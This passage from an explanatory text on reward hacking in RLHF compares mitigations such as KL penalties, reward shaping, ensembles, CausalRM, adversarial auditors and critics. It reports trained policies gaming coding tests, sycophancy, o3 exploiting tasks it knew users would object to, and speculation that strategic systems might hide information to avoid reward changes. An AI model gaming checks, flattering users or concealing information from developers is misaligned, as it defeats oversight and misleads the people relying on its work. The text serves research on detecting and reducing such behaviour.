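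Early stopping may work as well as a penalty, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Either way, the developer needs a measure of quality that she does not train on. In the legal experiment, accuracy fell early in training while the proxy reward rose.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a KL penalty with several other remedies on the same models. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Gaming" means hardcoding outputs or manipulating the tests in coding tasks.

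| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming rate | Programs passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
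| Auditor that discounts exploits | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty prevented 41% of the rise in sycophancy, but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. On code, it prevented only 25% of the rise in gaming, but 42% of the gain in working programs. Weaker incentives reduce both good and bad effects, in proportions that depend on the task.

### Designing the reward around the penalty

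A KL penalty also preserves faults in the reference policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the neutral reply at 2 and the other at 1. Training on those values with $\beta=1$ raises the neutral reply's share only to 23%. If the developer instead sets the rewards at 3 and 0, the neutral reply's share rises to 69%, and the average value to the user rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

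The best reward for the principal to set can differ from the principal's own valuation of a response, just as the best bonus for an employer to offer can differ from the value of the employee's work. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. The developer, as leader, chooses a reward between 0 and a cap $B$ for every response. The policy, as follower, maximises that reward minus the KL penalty. In their comparison with contract theory, the response is the outcome of the agent's work, the reward is the payment, and the cap is a limit on what the principal can pay.

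The developer's best strategy is provably to give the full reward $B$ to every response whose value exceeds a threshold, and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average value, because increasing a response's reward increases its share of the probability, which raises the average only if the response is better than average.

Suppose three answers have values of 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the cap lets training multiply an answer's weight by at most four. Rewarding only the best answer raises the average value from 0.7 to 1.19, while rewarding both of the better answers raises it to 1.12. The middle answer lowers the result because it is better than the starting average but worse than the average the policy can reach.

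In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from ten candidates per prompt and replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve. They tested the method on two 8B models, using it to steer word choice without retraining the models. Across six comparisons, it raised the average reward by 0.10 to 0.32 points compared with the same steering methods using the unshaped reward. Using the average of the sampled rewards as the threshold worked less well in both comparisons where they tried it.

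They also had GPT-4 compare the answers, and they report that their method won or tied 67% of the time on average against the unshaped versions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ties count in the method's favour. Two equally good methods that tied on 34% of prompts would each win or tie 67% of the time.

The game repairs the link between the reward model and the policy's behaviour, but it assumes that the learned reward is the user's true valuation, and the experiments measure success with that same reward. If the reward model overrates flattery, the threshold can give flattery the maximum reward. The cap offers some protection, since an answer with an extremely high score earns no more than one that comfortably passes the threshold.

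The advantage over a smaller penalty is also less clear than the political example suggests. Keeping the original rewards and dividing $\beta$ by three gives exactly the same policy. More generally, among policies with a given KL divergence, ideal training on the unshaped reward achieves the highest average reward. The threshold is optimal when the developer limits the range of the reward instead of the KL divergence.

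### Averaging several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ because of random choices during training. A response that exploits an error in one model may score badly with the others, so a developer can average all the models' scores. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

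Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why averaging reward models helps. They prove that, for bounded rewards, the loss from training on a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's typical error on responses from the reference policy. If the reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, averaging $n$ models divides the typical error by $\sqrt n$. This divides the limit on the loss by $\sqrt n$ too, so using four times as many models halves that limit.

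Raters' consistent mistakes break the assumption that errors average to zero. If the raters favour confident answers, every model trained on their choices can learn to favour them too. Suppose each model's error has a shared part of 1 point and an independent part that is typically 1 point. The typical total error is then 1.41 points for one model, 1.10 for an average of five and 1.005 for an average of a hundred, and it never falls below 1 however many models are averaged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

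In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, averaging prevented 53% of the rise in sycophancy, 61% of the increase in length and 31% of the rise in gaming, but it reduced helpfulness more than the KL penalty did. They also tested a method that looks for responses on which reward models disagree. This method can't detect an error that every model makes, and they attribute its weaker results to biases that the models share from their training data.

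Averaging the scores of several reward models may improve ordinary accuracy only slightly. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, found that an ensemble of small reward models predicted 69.9% of held-out choices, compared with 68.8% for a single model. Ensembles reduce only those errors in modeling raters' preferences that vary from one training run to another. The developer also has to train and run several models.

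### Separating quality from its appearance

Another approach is to change what the reward model can learn. CausalRM, designed by Yang and colleagues, divides the network's internal description of an answer into two parts. One part should contain whatever explains the raters' preferences, and only this part determines the score. The other should contain irrelevant features such as length.

The scoring part must predict the raters' choices while keeping as little other information as possible. Together, the scoring part and the supposedly irrelevant part must contain enough information to reconstruct the original description. Training also trains a small extra network to predict the raters' choices from the supposedly irrelevant part, and changes the main network to make this prediction fail.

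To test whether the design improves a policy, Yang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. The table gives averages for two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH.

| Reward model | Accuracy in predicting preferences | Policy's accuracy on problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM, which limits the information behind the score | 66.1% | 48.0% |
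| GoalRM, which learns to separate preferred from rejected answers | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

Developers who choose a reward model by accuracy alone can be misled, because models with similar accuracy can produce different policies. InfoRM predicted preferences almost as well as the standard model, but the policy trained on it became much worse at mathematics while its predicted reward kept rising.

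In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They tested the reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on the main test sets fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. Limiting the information behind the score may therefore provide much of the protection. However, the test used a stock phrase, which is much easier to separate from quality than agreement with a false belief is.

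The training goals do not fully explain the result, because the planted phrase helped to predict preferences and the additional network discourages predictive information from staying in the irrelevant part. The objective does not distinguish between a feature that predicts choices because it makes an answer better and one that predicts them because raters happen to like it. CausalRM can correct errors in how the reward model represents raters' preferences, but if raters reliably prefer flattery, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward it.

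Duan and colleagues take a related approach, using a reward model that adds up many non-negative features and pushes most of their weights towards zero. In a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for a standard reward model to 0.123. This is a large improvement, but a good reward model would probably show a negative correlation in this test.

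### Auditing for exploits

Beigi and colleagues try to catch exploits instead of removing every misleading feature in advance. They train one policy to find answers that score well without being good, and an "auditor" network to recognise them. The auditor's input is the reward model's internal activity rather than its score, because good answers and exploits can score equally well. They train the two against each other, so the policy keeps producing new exploits for the auditor to train on.

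The developer then fixes the auditor and trains the policy she intends to use. If the auditor gives an answer a probability $A$ of being genuine, the policy receives

$$r_{\text{gated}}=r\,A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how severely the auditor's doubts reduce the reward. With $\gamma=1$, an answer that scores 4 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.4, less than a plain answer that scores 2 and has a 90% chance.

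Among the remedies in the table, the auditor had the lowest rates of sycophancy and gaming, and it preserved nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits also helped, but left gaming at 32.3%, compared with 18.4% with the auditor. This suggests that the auditor adds something beyond better training examples. Even with the auditor, though, the gaming rate was nearly five times what it was before RLHF.

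The formula works as intended only for positive scores. If an answer scores −2 and the auditor gives it a 10% chance of being genuine, its reward rises to −0.2. The Bradley-Terry model does not fix where zero lies, so the developer must shift the scores before using the auditor.

The auditor also has an advantage over a typical reward model, because its examples of good answers are preferred responses that Beigi and colleagues checked against an objective measure for each task. The auditor can therefore correct some of the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's, but only where such a measure exists. Beigi and colleagues criticise other defences as static, although their own auditor stops learning before the final policy starts training. They argue that the auditor becomes robust by training against a policy that tries to evade it, which is plausible for exploits similar to those it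 has seen.

Both reward hacking and its suppression showed some transfer between tasks. A policy trained to exploit the reward in coding became 22.5% more sycophantic, and an auditor trained on one task helped to suppress exploits on others. The auditor result is encouraging because a developer cannot train an auditor for every task, but all the experiments used models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

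### Helping raters find errors

None of these methods helps much if the developer's evidence comes only from raters who cannot judge the work. An AI critic can help by pointing out possible errors before a rater decides. This brings the raters' judgements closer to what the developer would think if she could inspect the work herself.

Suppose a rater approves 60% of wrong answers. A critic then finds a real error in half of them, and she rejects every answer with an error she can confirm. She now approves only 30% of wrong answers. But if the critic also raises false objections to 20% of correct answers and she believes half of those objections, she will wrongly reject up to another 10% of correct answers. The critic helps most when its objections are easy to check, such as a claim that a line of code fails on a particular input.

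OpenAI researchers tested this idea in 2024 by training a model to criticise code. For bugs that arose naturally in a model's work, people preferred the critic's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

Developers often go further and let an AI judge, rather than a person, choose the better answer. In a small recent check on this practice, Duan and colleagues compared a model trained with their reward model to the original, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers 50% of the time and the original's 22% of the time. Two human experts judged 50 pairs of answers. The first preferred the trained model by 52% to 42%, and the second by 50% to 20%. The AI judge's margin was close to the second expert's but much larger than the first's. With only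 50 pairs, chance could easily explain the first expert's margin.

An AI judge can also share the policy's blind spots, especially if both come from the same model. METR's search for cheating suggests that an AI monitor works better when combined with other checks. If the developer trains the policy directly on the judge's verdicts, those verdicts become another proxy that the policy can exploit.

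### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's idea of planned renegotiation has a direct equivalent in RLHF. The developer trains a policy, asks raters to compare its new answers, updates the reward model and trains the policy again. Anthropic did this with an early assistant in 2022, updating the reward model and policy about once a week.

New comparisons help because training makes the reward model's errors more common in the policy's answers. In the example with persuasive but harmful answers, these start at 5% of all answers, so about 98 of every 1,000 random pairs contain at least one. After training with $\beta=0.5$, they make up 40% of answers and appear in about 636 of every 1,000 pairs. If the high score was the reward model's mistake, raters have many more chances to correct it.

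Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model once on exploits that a policy had found. Sycophancy in the final model fell from 67.6% to 43.1% and gaming fell from 56.9% to 32.3%, but helpfulness also fell, from 79.2 to 70.4. Their method searched for exploits deliberately instead of collecting ordinary human comparisons, so it probably found more of them than routine renegotiation would.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that repeatedly updating the reward model could greatly increase the true reward, but they assumed that each new reward model was as accurate as the last. This becomes harder as the policy's answers improve, because raters need more time to find the remaining errors and may mistake a more persuasive answer for a more accurate one. New comparisons bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, but if the raters approve of harmful answers, more comparisons train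 the reward model to favor those answers.

The prospect of renegotiation can give human agents a reason to underperform. A technician who expects the owner to raise his targets after a good year may hold back now. A policy that does not anticipate retraining has no such reason, so renegotiation should be easier with a model. That advantage would disappear with the strongly strategic systems that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, which might hide information to stop the developer from changing the reward.

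### Law, custom and written constitutions

However often a developer revises the reward, it will omit some situations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over and continues, because the reward does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around the vase.

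The worker's contract does not mention vases either, but law and custom add *implied terms*, obligations the parties never wrote down. She knows that people generally object to others breaking their property. She may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or face her colleagues' disapproval. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI researchers should build systems that can connect an incomplete reward to this wider body of rules, as people do with contracts.

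In 2018 this seemed to require teaching a machine a lot about human life. A modern language model has already learned much of it from text and would probably predict that the owner wants the vase left intact. The harder problem is getting the model to act on that prediction. o3 exploited some of METR's tasks even though it could state that the user would not want this. The worker would expect to suffer for breaking the vase, but a policy that exploits a faulty test earns a reward.

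Developers can try to supply the missing terms by writing a constitution or model specification, which describes how they want their models to behave and includes general principles for situations they did not foresee. To train a model with such a document, a developer can write example answers that follow the principles, give the principles to raters, or have an AI judge compare answers against them and reward the better one. DeepSeek's rubrics work in a similar way but list criteria for particular kinds of task. With clear principles, raters and AI judges no longer have to guess what the developer wants.

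But a document has little effect if the rest of the reward conflicts with it. OpenAI had already written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, but it did not enforce the rule when it added thumbs-up ratings to the reward and released the flattering GPT-4o update.

Instructing models not to cheat has also had mixed results. It reduced cheating by Claude Mythos Preview but did little to change o3's behaviour. Those tests gave the instruction at the time of use, so they do not show what training on a constitution would achieve.

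Anthropic's experiment with permission to cheat is more encouraging, because it suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on the rules in force at the time. A constitution might shape that learning in the same way, but the experiment changed one specific rule and did not test general principles.

When the parties to a human contract disagree, a court can also decide what they would have wanted, using information that was not available when they signed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that leaving a gap for such a third party to fill can be better than trying to write a complete contract at the start. A developer could ask reviewers to rule on difficult cases, add their decisions to the specification and use them in the next round of training. Courts learn of most disputes because an injured party complains, but a user who receives a convincing wrong answer may never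 find out that it was wrong. The developer would therefore also need to look for unreported cases.
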